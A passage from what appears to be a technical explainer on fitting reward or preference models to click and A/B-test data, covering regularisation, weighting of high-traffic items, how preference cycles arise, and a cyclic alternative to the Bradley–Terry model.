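Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only outputs for the same prompt. With click data, though, comparing texts for different items would bring back the effects that the intercept removes.

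Fitting counts does not remove chance from the data, so training still needs early stopping or a penalty on large scores. Without either, a large network can memorise the library's 17% lead, although the best estimate of the true lead is only 3.9% if τ is 10%. The platform should scale down counts that include repeated views by the same person, and it may also need to limit the weight of items with very many views. Otherwise an item with a million views would count as much as 500 items with 2,000 views each, although it may offer only one contrast in wording.

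### When one score per output is justified

All these methods give each output a single score, which makes a cycle impossible. If A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. This assumption is right for A/B tests of one metric in one population, because each text has one true CTR. Small tests may still produce a cycle by chance, but more traffic will remove it.

Two-way votes can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose a third of the library's readers prefer A to B to C, another third prefer B to C to A, and the rest prefer C to A to B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. An A/B test on the same readers compares average click rates instead, so its true results have a consistent order.

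Real cycles can appear when the tests use different audiences. If the library compares A with B among students, B with C among parents and C with A among pensioners, each of the three may win once, even with unlimited traffic. Including the audience in the input *x* solves this, because each group then has its own order.

Labels can also form a cycle when there are several metrics and the label goes to the text that wins on most of them. Suppose clicks rank the texts A, B, C, purchases rank them B, C, A, and retention ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three metrics. A weighted sum of the metrics with fixed weights avoids the cycle because it gives each text a single score.

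Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a model that can represent cycles. In its simplest form, each output has two coordinates, *a* and *b*, and the log-odds that output 1 beats output 2 are

$$a_1b_2-a_2b_1.$$

If *b* is the same for every output, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Three outputs spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle. In tests, the full model learned cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. However, when preferences form a cycle, best-of-N has no clear winner to choose. A platform that finds cycles in its click data should first check whether the tests differed in audience or metric.
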